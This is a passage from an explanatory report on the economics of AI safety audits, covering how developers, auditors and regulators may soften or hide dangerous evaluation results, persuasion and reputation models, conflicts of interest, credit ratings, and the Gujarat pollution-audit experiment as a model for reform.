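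Mahzoon concludes that a decision-maker gains by choosing the last intermediary carefully, and compares that role to a vice president's. In the example, a final reviewer with a limit of 1 per cent would leave only one dangerous model among those cleared. The reviewer must still want safe models released, because a reviewer who wanted every model refused would leave the regulator no better informed than if nobody had run a test.

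Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, prove that a single mediator never makes the sender (here, the developer) better off than reporting directly. Adding a second mediator can improve the sender's position, because the first may leave a report alone for fear that blurring it would lead the second to blur it further. They also describe earlier work on networks in which messages travel both ways. A sender with two separate routes to the receiver can detect interference on one and resend the report on the other, so it does as well as if it reported directly. This protects the report even when interference would have served the public, so the developers in the example would get all 175 models cleared again.

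These models assume that parties commit to their rules in advance, but AI auditors rarely publish a rule for which findings they will mention. The models also assume that nobody after the developer can produce new evidence. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) study parties who can add evidence and find that adding a party at the start of the sequence cannot make the outcome less informative. An auditor that runs its own tests is closer to this case than one that only reads the developer's test results.

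### Where one check does the most good

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer reports 40 per cent of its bad results as good, an auditor does the same with 20 per cent of the bad results it receives, and a regulator with 30 per cent. No party reports a good result as bad. The probability that a bad result is still reported as bad after all three steps is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If 300 models out of 1,000 had bad results, the public would hear about 101 of them. The other 199 would be among 899 models reported as safe, so 22 per cent of those safety reports would be false.

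A checker compares the report one party received with the report it passed on and corrects any difference. The table shows how often a bad result reaches the public if the checker never makes a mistake.

| What the checker compares | Bad results that reach the public |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| The auditor's report with the developer's | 42% |
| The regulator's summary with the auditor's report | 48% |
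| The developer's report with the raw logs | 56% |
| The public statement with the raw logs | 100% |

Checking a single party helps most when it is the one that softens reports most often, wherever it stands in the chain. But cost matters too. If checking the developer means reading the logs at a cost of 5, as in the earlier example, and checking the regulator means comparing two short documents at a cost of 1, the first check adds 22 percentage points and the second adds 14. Someone with a small budget might therefore start with the regulator's summary, but they would have to be outside the agency, such as a legislator or journalist, and have a copy of the auditor's report.

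Comparing the public statement with the raw logs can reveal a missing bad result no matter which party left it out. However, this check requires the most access, and whoever makes the comparison might also shade the result. If that person let one false statement in five stand, 87 per cent of bad results would reach the public. The comparison would also miss weak elicitation.

Adding parties who only repeat what they have heard makes a bad result less likely to survive intact. If a newspaper softened one bad result in ten, the survival rate without any check would fall from 34 to 30 per cent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of AI agents, in which each lossy step weakens the original signal by the same factor. The paper concludes that a chain helps only when its intermediate steps add new evidence. A newspaper that obtained some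 of the logs could therefore do more good than one that summarised the regulator's press release.

Real parties would not keep their softening rates fixed. An auditor who wanted the model cleared might have left most of the softening to the developer. If a check stopped the developer and the auditor's rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent in response, only 35 per cent of bad results would reach the public, barely more than with no check. Alternatively, a developer that expected a check might report honestly even if none took place. In Mahzoon's model, comparing the auditor's report with the developer's could reveal nothing, since the developer does all the concealing. Both possibilities are reasons to check at least some randomly chosen reports against the raw logs, instead of always checking the same party.

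### Publishing facts or publishing a conclusion

How much a later reader can check depends on what the auditor publishes. In the fictional case of the practice network, an auditor could write that the model broke in on three of 40 attempts, and list the tools and time it had. Or the auditor could write that it reviewed confidential material and considers the risk acceptable. Both statements might be honest, but only the first would let a reader notice that the model exceeded the developer's own danger threshold.

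Buck, who works at Redwood Research, calls the second approach "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean the term as a criticism and expects to replace it. He applies it to reports whose conclusions rely on unstated facts. Reporting a plain fact that readers cannot check is not evidence-laundering. Readers have to trust that the auditor is not lying about the three successes, but they do not have to trust its judgement of what they mean.

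Buck says METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied on private company information, while Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' chain of thought did not. Assessors may also keep their own secrets, as Buck says METR and AISI do with their dangerous-capability tests. Some of that secrecy is justified because it makes the tasks harder to train for.

When an auditor publishes the facts behind its conclusion, specialists can reach a different conclusion if the auditor has misjudged the danger or softened its findings to please the client. A journalist can also compare the published figures with the regulator's summary, which is the easy check in the example above. If the auditor publishes only its conclusion, everyone further along the chain has to accept it or ignore it, so it works like cheap talk backed by the auditor's reputation.

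An auditor that publishes only its conclusion may be shown much more evidence. A developer might share its full logs and records of internal disagreements if they will stay private, but only a few harmless documents if it expects them to be published. Publishing the details could also help attackers or competitors. For readers who could not interpret the logs anyway, a competent judgement based on all the evidence can be more useful than a few published figures.

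Comparing companies adds to this difficulty. Buck thinks a ranking can push developers to behave better, but if an assessor relies on private information, a developer that expects to rank badly has more to lose by sharing it. He describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. The public learns something about the general level of risk but not which developer to worry about.

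An assessor also has to decide what to conclude when a developer refuses to share something. If it makes its best guess, a developer with surprisingly bad results does better by hiding them. Assuming the worst removes that advantage, but the ratings may then no longer be the assessor's honest estimates. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An assessor could partly avoid this problem by publishing both its best estimate and the score it assigns for missing evidence, so readers can tell which part of a bad rating reflects secrecy.

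An auditor that publishes every fact it has may still be repeating facts supplied by the developer. Buck distinguishes producing facts, for instance by testing a company's security with an attack, from analysing existing evidence. He expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter for judging the most serious risks, with companies reporting the rest. He also sees little reason for one organisation to do both jobs, because they require different skills. An analyst's report should therefore state where each fact came from. "The model failed all 40 attempts" is weaker evidence if the auditor copied it from the developer's summary than if the auditor ran the attempts.

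Publishing some facts while withholding others can work if readers can see what is missing. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes a format for records that pass between organisations, in which each shortened version lists the fields it includes and omits and stays linked to the original. A recipient can then reject a version as too incomplete to rely on without seeing the private record. A digital signature can show who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record can still be false or omit something important.

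Disclosing more normally makes a claim easier to check but reduces confidentiality, as *OreProof* (2026) notes about mineral supply chains. Cryptographic proofs may weaken that trade-off, but an auditor reporting on the practice network could improve on a bare conclusion without them. It could publish the number of attempts and successes, the tools and time allowed, the threshold, and who ran the test, while withholding the commands that the model used to break in. Attackers would learn little from those details, and a reader could still tell that the model had crossed the threshold.

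## When nobody knows which party is biased

A regulator that knows an auditor favours the developer can adjust for that bias when reading the auditor's reports. Outsiders are rarely so sure, because an auditor who would report a bad result whatever the consequences may look the same as one who would soften it. This incentive uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a party is biased or in which direction, makes people believe honest reports less and makes it harder to decide whom to blame for a false one.

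### Two suspects instead of one

*Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li, 2010) studies a government that can brief a newspaper instead of addressing the public itself. The same analysis fits a developer that reports to the public through an auditor. An AI system is either safe or dangerous, with equal probability. The developer runs a test that is right more often than not and reports "safe" or "dangerous" to the auditor. The auditor has no evidence of its own and sends one of the same two words to the public, which never sees the developer's report.

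The public then chooses an action between 0 and 1, such as how widely to use the system, and does best by matching the action to the probability that the system is safe. Later it learns the truth and decides how honest the other two are likely to be. The developer and the auditor are each either honest or biased, independently of each other. An honest party always passes on what it knows. A biased party wants the action to be as high as possible but also wants to look honest, so its payoff is:

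action + weight × the public's final belief that the party is honest

In a simplified case, the developer's test is perfect, each party is equally likely to be honest or biased, and biased parties always report "safe". Of 400 systems, 200 are safe and 200 are dangerous. If developers report directly to the public, the honest ones admit that 100 of the dangerous systems are dangerous and the biased ones call the other 100 safe. The public hears "safe" 300 times, and 200 of those reports are true, so it can be 67 per cent confident in a "safe" report. If the reports go through auditors, biased auditors change half of the 100 honest admissions to "safe". The public then hears "safe" 350 times, and its confidence falls to 57 per cent.

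Using an auditor therefore makes a biased developer's claim less believable, but it also protects the developer if the claim proves false. When a developer reports directly and its claim proves false, the public knows it lied, because an honest developer would not have called a dangerous system safe. With auditors, the developer told the truth and the auditor changed it in 50 of the 150 false reports, so the public must allow a one-in-three chance that the developer was honest. The chance that the auditor was honest is also one in three, because in another 50 cases an honest auditor passed on a developer's lie.

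### Why the two parties' honesty rises and falls together

Biased parties may sometimes admit bad results. Suppose a biased developer gives its reputation a weight of 1 and speaks directly to the public. If biased developers always lied, a lie would raise the action by 0.67 but lower the developer's reputation by 1, so it would do better to admit the danger. As biased developers admit more bad results, "safe" becomes more believable and an admission improves their reputation less. The gain and loss from lying balance at 0.75 each, when biased developers admit a third of their bad results. If they report through auditors, and biased auditors always say "safe", the developers admit only 9 per cent of their bad results.

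A more honest auditor makes the developer's lies more persuasive, which encourages lying, but also leaves the developer with more of the blame, which discourages it. Li proves that the effect on blame is larger. In the simplified case, when the public first hears "safe", there is a one-in-seven chance (50 out of 350) that the auditor changed an honest admission. That chance rises to one in three once the public learns that the report was false, so the auditor's honesty matters more when the public assigns blame than when it decides what to believe. Replacing an auditor who may be biased with one known to be honest raises confidence in "safe" by about a sixth, from 57 to 67 per cent, but raises the developer's loss from lying by half, from 0.67 to 1.

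The result reverses if the auditor might have the opposite bias, like a campaign group that wants every system restricted. If the auditor is biased, it changes "safe" to "dangerous". The public knows this, so it still sees a 40 per cent chance that a system reported as dangerous is safe. A successful lie by the developer then raises the public's belief that the system is safe from 40 to 67 per cent, instead of from zero. The developer's reputational loss also shrinks, but by less, so the developer lies less often than it would if it spoke directly. It lies more as the auditor becomes more honest.

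The table applies Li's formulas to a biased developer with a weight of 1.

| Unwelcome reports that a biased auditor passes on unchanged | Bad results the developer admits if the auditor may share its bias | Bad results the developer admits if the auditor may have the opposite bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 74% |
| Half | 16% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 33% |

These figures don't justify hiring hostile auditors. The public's error, measured by squared distance as before, is 0.25 with no reports and 0.125 when the developer speaks directly. It is 0.21 with the possibly friendly auditor in the first row and 0.19 with the possibly hostile one, so an auditor that adds no evidence leaves the public worse informed than direct reporting in both cases. The developer admits far more to the auditor in the hostile case, but the auditor then hides many good results.

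If the two parties may share a bias, however, a regulator can influence one through the other. A regulator that cannot reach a foreign developer could increase the auditor's penalty for lying, and the developer would become more honest too. But if an auditor is about to close and no longer cares about its reputation, the developer can lie more safely.

### Longer chains and the choice to use an auditor

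Each additional party that might share the developer's bias gives the public someone else to suspect, and Li shows that every biased party then lies more, wherever it stands in the chain. If everyone has a weight of 1, biased developers admit 33 per cent of bad results when they speak directly, 10 per cent with one intermediary, 4 per cent with two and 2 per cent with three. With three intermediaries, a report of "safe" leaves the public only 52 per cent confident that the report is true. By contrast, with hard evidence and known biases, adding ten auditors who all favoured the developer would do no harm.

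A careless intermediary, such as a journalist who sometimes confuses "safe" and "dangerous", can have a similar effect. The journalist's mistakes give a lying developer someone else to blame, but also make the lie less persuasive. Li finds that a little confusion makes developers lie more if they care a lot about their reputation or already have a very good one. Other developers may become more honest.

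A developer may also choose whether to use an auditor before it knows its test result. Suppose biased developers and biased auditors always report "safe", and the public infers nothing from the choice. Reporting directly gives a biased developer an average payoff of 0.67 plus 0.25 times its weight on reputation, while using an auditor gives it 0.57 plus 0.42 times that weight. The developer prefers to report directly if its weight is below about 0.57, because the public is more likely to believe it. If its weight is somewhat higher, it prefers to use an auditor who will share the blame.

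In the full analysis, the public does draw conclusions from a developer's choice of whether to use an auditor. Even so, when the auditor cares little about its own reputation, biased developers with moderate concern for theirs use auditors more often than honest developers do. Hiring an auditor is therefore not good evidence of honesty on its own. Some of these biased developers also prefer an auditor the public trusts less, because it would put little of the blame on one with a spotless reputation, so an auditor might gain work by looking biased, regardless of who pays its fees.

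Experiments disagree about whether people blame a party less when it acts through someone else. In Coffman's (2011) *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, observers could punish players who kept money from a poorer player, and they punished less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even a completely passive one. By Li's logic, a passive intermediary should take no blame because it could not have changed anything, so real observers may be more forgiving than her theory predicts. But Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame* found that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. Both experiments concern unfair divisions of money, so they are only indirect evidence about false safety reports.

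### When the auditor has better evidence

Some auditors run their own tests. *Well‐Informed Intermediaries in Strategic Communication* (Li, 2012) models an intermediary who knows more than the sender, like a doctor who hears about a drug from its manufacturer. In this case, one party's honesty no longer increases with the other's. A larger penalty for lying by the sender makes a biased intermediary distort more, and the receiver may be worse off.

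Li (2007) sets out the steps in *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries*, an earlier version. An honest auditor ignores the developer's report and reports its own, more accurate result. A biased auditor whose own test shows danger looks at the developer's report before deciding whether to lie. If the developer also reported danger, a "safe" report from the auditor would probably prove false and ruin its reputation. If the developer reported "safe", the auditor has some reason to hope that its own test was wrong.

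That hope is stronger if the developer is more honest. Suppose the developer's test is right 70 per cent of the time and the auditor's 95 per cent. The auditor's test shows danger, but the developer reports "safe". If half of developers are biased and always report "safe", the system has a 6 per cent chance of being safe. If every developer reported truthfully, the chance would be 11 per cent. A biased auditor could then report "safe" with less risk of exposure. It would also earn less credit for reporting danger, because the public might think it had merely copied the developer's admission.

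With these two accuracies and even odds that each party is honest, Li calculates that raising the developer's weight on reputation from 1 to 2 harms the public when the auditor's own weight is between 0.7 and 0.9. The developer's reports improve, but they were the weaker evidence, and the auditor misuses them to override the stronger evidence. Li suggests either greatly increasing the developer's penalty for lying or changing the auditor's incentives instead. Increasing the auditor's penalty for lying helps most when its concern for reputation is low to moderate, and achieves almost nothing once that concern is very high.

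A penalty that only developers face is therefore safer when auditors just summarise company documents than when they run better tests of their own. But the warning probably applies to few AI audits today. Li assumes the sender has weak information, whereas a developer usually has the logs, the unprotected model and more time to test. A biased auditor with a shallow test would do less damage by deferring to an honest developer with a thorough one.

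The public could also hear from the two parties separately. In Li's analysis, each party's honesty then again encourages the other's. If the auditor reports more truthfully, it is more likely to contradict a developer's false "safe", so the developer gains less by lying. Each party also takes the full blame for its own report. Separate reports help most when both parties care about their reputations. If both are so biased that they always report "safe", the second report only makes the first more convincing.

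### Honest parties who hold back

So far in this report, honest parties have always reported what they know. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an honest adviser who worries about looking biased. The adviser wants the listener to make a good decision today, but also to trust later advice.

Suppose an auditor's test is right 75 per cent of the time and the public thinks the auditor is equally likely to be honest or biased towards the developer. Honest auditors report their results, and biased ones always say "safe". An auditor that says "dangerous" must be honest, so the public's belief in its honesty rises from 50 to 100 per cent. If an auditor says "safe" and is wrong, that belief falls to 20 per cent. Even if it says "safe" and is right, the belief falls to 43 per cent, because biased auditors say "safe" more often. An honest auditor that believes a system is safe can therefore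 protect its reputation by calling it dangerous.

Morris shows that if future decisions matter enough, the adviser's report conveys no information. Honest auditors would say "dangerous" so often that the public would learn nothing from the word. This can happen even if an auditor cares about its reputation only because it wants to be believed next year, when a system really is dangerous. Li likewise concludes that her own analysis holds if honest parties care only a little about their reputations but fails if they care a great deal.

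The direction of the suspected bias determines which results go unreported. Honest auditors may exaggerate danger if the public suspects them of helping developers, while a researcher whose colleagues suspect alarmism may play down a frightening result. Morris also considers an adviser who might be biased either way. With only two possible reports, an honest adviser can tell the truth, because neither report clearly looks biased. With more possible reports, advisers cluster in the middle, as an auditor might by calling every system a "moderate" risk. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which unbiased experts instead deliberately take the unpopular position to improve their reputation.

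According to Morris, the public can still gain from judging advisers. Worry about reputation makes biased advisers lie less, and the public learns which advisers to trust. These benefits can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on how important the present decision is compared with later ones. Honest advice is also safer if the adviser can later prove what it saw, so an auditor's overall opinion is more vulnerable than a result backed by logs.

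Proof does not always solve the problem, because holding evidence can itself look suspicious. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) describes a person who has a fact that others can verify and must decide whether to share it. Suppose 50 researchers are unbiased and 50 want a system released. Ten of the unbiased researchers find proof that an alarming test used a broken tool, and so do 20 of the biased ones, who looked harder. If everyone with the proof shared it, only a third of those sharing it would be unbiased, compared with 57 per cent of those who stayed silent. An unbiased researcher who cares enough about looking unbiased will therefore keep quiet, even though the proof is useful.

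If unbiased people are more likely than biased people to find the fact, sharing it improves their reputation and the problem disappears. For other cases, Orzach proposes that people commit to a disclosure policy before they know what they will find. An unbiased researcher can promise to publish everything, and anyone who promises less looks biased. Publishing the result later then reveals nothing more about the researcher's motives. Someone else has to enforce the promise, such as a journal or sponsor that requires researchers to publish every planned result and forbids them to publish unplanned ones.

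Another reason to register AI tests in advance is that registration protects an honest auditor who finds an unpopular result. But Orzach finds that committing in advance can backfire when people care little about their reputations, because biased people may then commit to a selective policy that suits them. So a developer should not be allowed to register a plan to publish only the tests it passes.

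### Whether to reveal who is biased

When nobody knows which way each party is biased, an obvious response is to publish everyone's conflicts of interest. Verifiable evidence alone does not make this unnecessary. In *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2025), an expert discloses genuine data to a decision maker who does not know which way the expert leans. The expert still moves the decision in the direction they want, and some experts get exactly the decision they would have chosen.

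But naming the biased parties can weaken their reason to be honest. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, study a panel of experts who each have a tie that favours one conclusion. The experts submit signed reports, and the public later learns the truth and judges each expert's ability. An auditor can keep the ties secret, name each expert's tie, or publish only how many experts lean each way.

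If the public knows that a reviewer has a tie to the developer, it partly excuses a favourable report as predictable, so the reviewer loses less reputation by following its interest. When nearly all reviewers on a large panel follow their interests, the reputational reward for reporting evidence against one's interest is four times as large if the ties are secret as it is if the public knows who has which tie. It is five times as large as with named ties if the public knows only how many reviewers have ties on each side. If the reports are the same, the public also learns as much about the question from these numbers as it would from the names. Suppose six of ten reviewers have ties that favour "safe" and four have ties that favour "dangerous". If seven report "safe", at least one of them must have gone against its interest.

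This could suit a panel that reviews a developer's risk report, if the reviewers submit their judgements before anyone publishes the count. It works only if outsiders cannot guess who has which tie. In AI evaluation they often could, because few people have the necessary skills and their employers are often public knowledge. The panel could also end up in an uninformative equilibrium in which everyone follows their own interest. Naming conflicts of interest also has other uses, such as deciding who should not be on the panel.

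### If the truth never comes out

Reputation restrains the parties in Li's analysis mainly because the public eventually learns whether the system was safe. The public may never learn this when the risk is a rare catastrophe, since a dangerous ability can go unused for years. If only one dangerous system in 100 causes a visible disaster while the developer still cares about its reputation, almost every false report that a system is safe will appear to be true.

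In the simplified case, a developer that speaks directly and gives its reputation a weight of 1 admits a third of its bad results. If the truth never comes out, the same developer admits none, and the public can judge it only by what it reports. Of the 300 developers that report "safe", 100 are honest, so the public gives each a one-in-three chance of being honest, whether or not its system is dangerous. Honest developers of safe systems therefore lose as much trust as liars do.

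Without later discovery, sharing blame with an auditor also stops mattering. The developer's gain from lying falls from 0.67 to 0.57, but its reputational loss falls by the same amount because the public assigns blame using the same information it used to decide what to believe. Concern for reputation can still have some effect if it is strong enough. A developer that gives reputation a weight of 3 would admit half of its bad results without later discovery and all of them with it.

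A regulator could create the later discovery itself by using better tools to rerun a random sample of old tests, including those with a reported result of "safe". The developer with a weight of 1 would admit 14 per cent of its bad results if such checks revealed the truth half the time, but only 3 per cent if they revealed it one time in ten. The checks would also have to come soon enough to affect a reputation that the developer still values. A company racing to release a product before its rivals may care much less about what people will think in five years.

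A check can reveal that a report was false without showing who changed it. A sealed copy of what the developer told the auditor, opened after the check, would show who did. Suppose biased auditors always say "safe" and the developer again has a weight of 1. Even a biased developer would then admit every bad result to the auditor, compared with 9 per cent without the sealed copy. The auditor would hide the danger half the time anyway, so the developer would gain less by lying, and it would take the full blame if it did. The public would still hear "safe" too often, but it could trace the lie to the auditor.

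Poor testing can also hide dishonesty. If weak elicitation let four in ten dangerous systems pass, honest developers would sometimes report "safe" by mistake. After a developer sent a false "safe" report directly to the public, the public would still see a 29 per cent chance that the developer was honest. This would protect the developer's reputation almost as much as the auditor did. Li finds that when honest mistakes are possible, a biased sender with an excellent reputation may always lie, because one false report barely damages that reputation.

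Li also assumes that the auditor's bias is independent of the developer's. That is doubtful if the developer chooses the auditor, since a biased developer may look for one that shares its bias. The public would then have less reason to think that at least one party in the chain is honest.

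## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that starts out unbiased can become biased if the developer hires it, because it has a reason to please the developer if it wants next year's contract. This arrangement is normal outside AI too. In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited company hired the auditor directly.

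### The price of an auditor's silence

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this conflict in 1986 as a problem of collusion. A principal, such as a regulator, relies on a supervisor, such as an auditor, to watch an agent, such as a developer. If the supervisor obtains hard evidence that would hurt the agent, both can gain by hiding it and sharing what the agent saves. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) credits Tirole with starting the research on rules that withstand such deals.

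In the earlier example, clearance is worth 100 to the developer. If an auditor finds logs showing that the model is over the danger threshold, the developer would pay the auditor up to 100 to hide them. An auditor that earns the same fee whatever it reports has no financial reason to refuse even 10. To rule out every such deal, the regulator would have to offer the auditor at least 100 for handing over the logs. With three dangerous models in ten, this reward averages 30 per audit, assuming the auditor always finds the evidence. The possibility of collusion therefore makes supervision more expensive even if nobody pays a bribe.

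A company can reward an auditor for a favourable report with repeat business instead of cash. An auditor that makes a profit of 20 a year from a client, and expects to keep it for five more years, loses 100 if the client leaves. Both sides know this, so neither has to mention it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes other ties, such as owning shares in the audited company or hoping for a job there. It gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

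### What happened with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Investors relied on these grades, but many top-rated securities turned out to be backed by risky mortgages.

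The crash alone does not prove that fees corrupted the ratings, since the agencies might have misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that separate these explanations better. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better judgement available than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

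### Evaluators who want to be let back in

AI evaluators, the outside specialists who test models or review a developer's safety practices, often need the developer's money and nearly always need its permission. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and anonymous, and it does not establish that any evaluator has softened a finding, but outsiders could seldom detect this from the published report.

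Brundage and colleagues also think assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models. They add that hostile press coverage of reported incidents may encourage assessors to tone down their conclusions. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who examine models without an invitation also risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

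An evaluator that takes no fees from developers can still depend on them. METR runs on donations and says it discloses any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. However, developers have given it access to their models and credits to run them. If METR offended a developer, it would keep its income but might lose access to the models it studies.

Developers have also set the terms of access. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR said that nobody should call that work an audit. Its access has since improved, and in 2026 it worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, they had six days and could not query the model involved, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026)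 report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

Evaluators also need the developer's employees to speak to them freely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator with a generous contract would learn less from staff who were afraid to talk.

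Evaluators sometimes have an incentive to report alarming results. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening findings about what a model can do attract journalists and can help advertise the developer's product. An evaluator might therefore gain by exaggerating an ability while staying quiet about weak safeguards.

One proposal is to pay AI evaluators from a common pool, so that no developer pays its own evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Nobody has tested it on AI companies, but Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on polluters.

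### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting industrial plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

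In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants to come under new rules and left the other 240 under the existing system as a control group.

Under these rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then independently repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a backcheck but not when one would happen. The colleges had no stake in the market because they were licensed for a different class of plant.

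In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors who were most accurate when compared with the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. Near the end of that year the colleges also made surprise backchecks at control plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

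| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Some reported clean plants as dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a figure near the limit was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

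The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The drop therefore did not come from better auditors joining. The auditors evidently knew how to report honestly and did so when they had an incentive to. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as the remaining cluster of dust readings below the limit shows.

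Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator cut off utilities or threatened closure in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

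The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers give reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those plants' records of past violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that each part depended on the others. A better-paid auditor could still invent readings if nobody checked them. Backchecks would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip some of the work if the fee did not cover all of it.

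The accuracy bonus began a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Pollution readings reported under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while readings in the control group did not jump. This is consistent with the bonus making auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

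The backchecks alone may also have improved accuracy. When the colleges began visiting control plants, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate, even though the plants still paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

Two years may also be too short to show how people would adapt. The researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform costs roughly $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water are worth $7,300, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

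### Pollution readings and AI tests

Like a pollution reading, an AI test score is a number that a second team can measure again and compare with a limit. The AI model may be easier to recheck, since a saved copy stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But chance still affects the score. In the fictional case of the model that broke into a practice network in three of 40 attempts, an honest repeat would produce no successes about 4 per cent of the time. One disagreement would therefore be weak evidence against an auditor. The Gujarat bonus averaged readings of nine pollutants, and an AI version would likewise need many tests per auditor.

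The comparison is much weaker when an auditor claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures, but AI testers have no standard method for eliciting abilities. A second team that repeated a weak test exactly would only reproduce its result. If the team tried harder and found the ability, the first auditor might have been dishonest or just less skilled. Paying auditors for accuracy could then punish honest ones for attempting difficult work.

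The market for AI audits would be smaller too. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, so a plant could not expect to get a particular one. If only three organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, random assignment gives each of them a one-in-three chance of facing the same developer next time, so each still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Backchecks would also be rare because there would be few audits. A 20 per cent backcheck rate applied to 20 audits a year means four backchecks, and some auditors might go years without one.

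Gujarat's plants had to submit audits or risk closure, and they could not punish an assigned auditor by refusing it entry the following year. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool would stop them depending on developers for fees, but they would still depend on developers for access. The reform most likely to work for AI is therefore the full set of Gujarat reforms plus a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw. Even then, the pollution results suggest that accurate reports change behaviour mainly where the regulator is likely to act on them.

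### Secretly testing the auditor

Backchecks require someone to repeat the auditor's work. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes giving the monitor some cases whose answers the employer already knows.

His example is Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for one of the two answers, Bob will give that answer without counting. With a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he does not. Bob then has to count to know which answer will get him paid.

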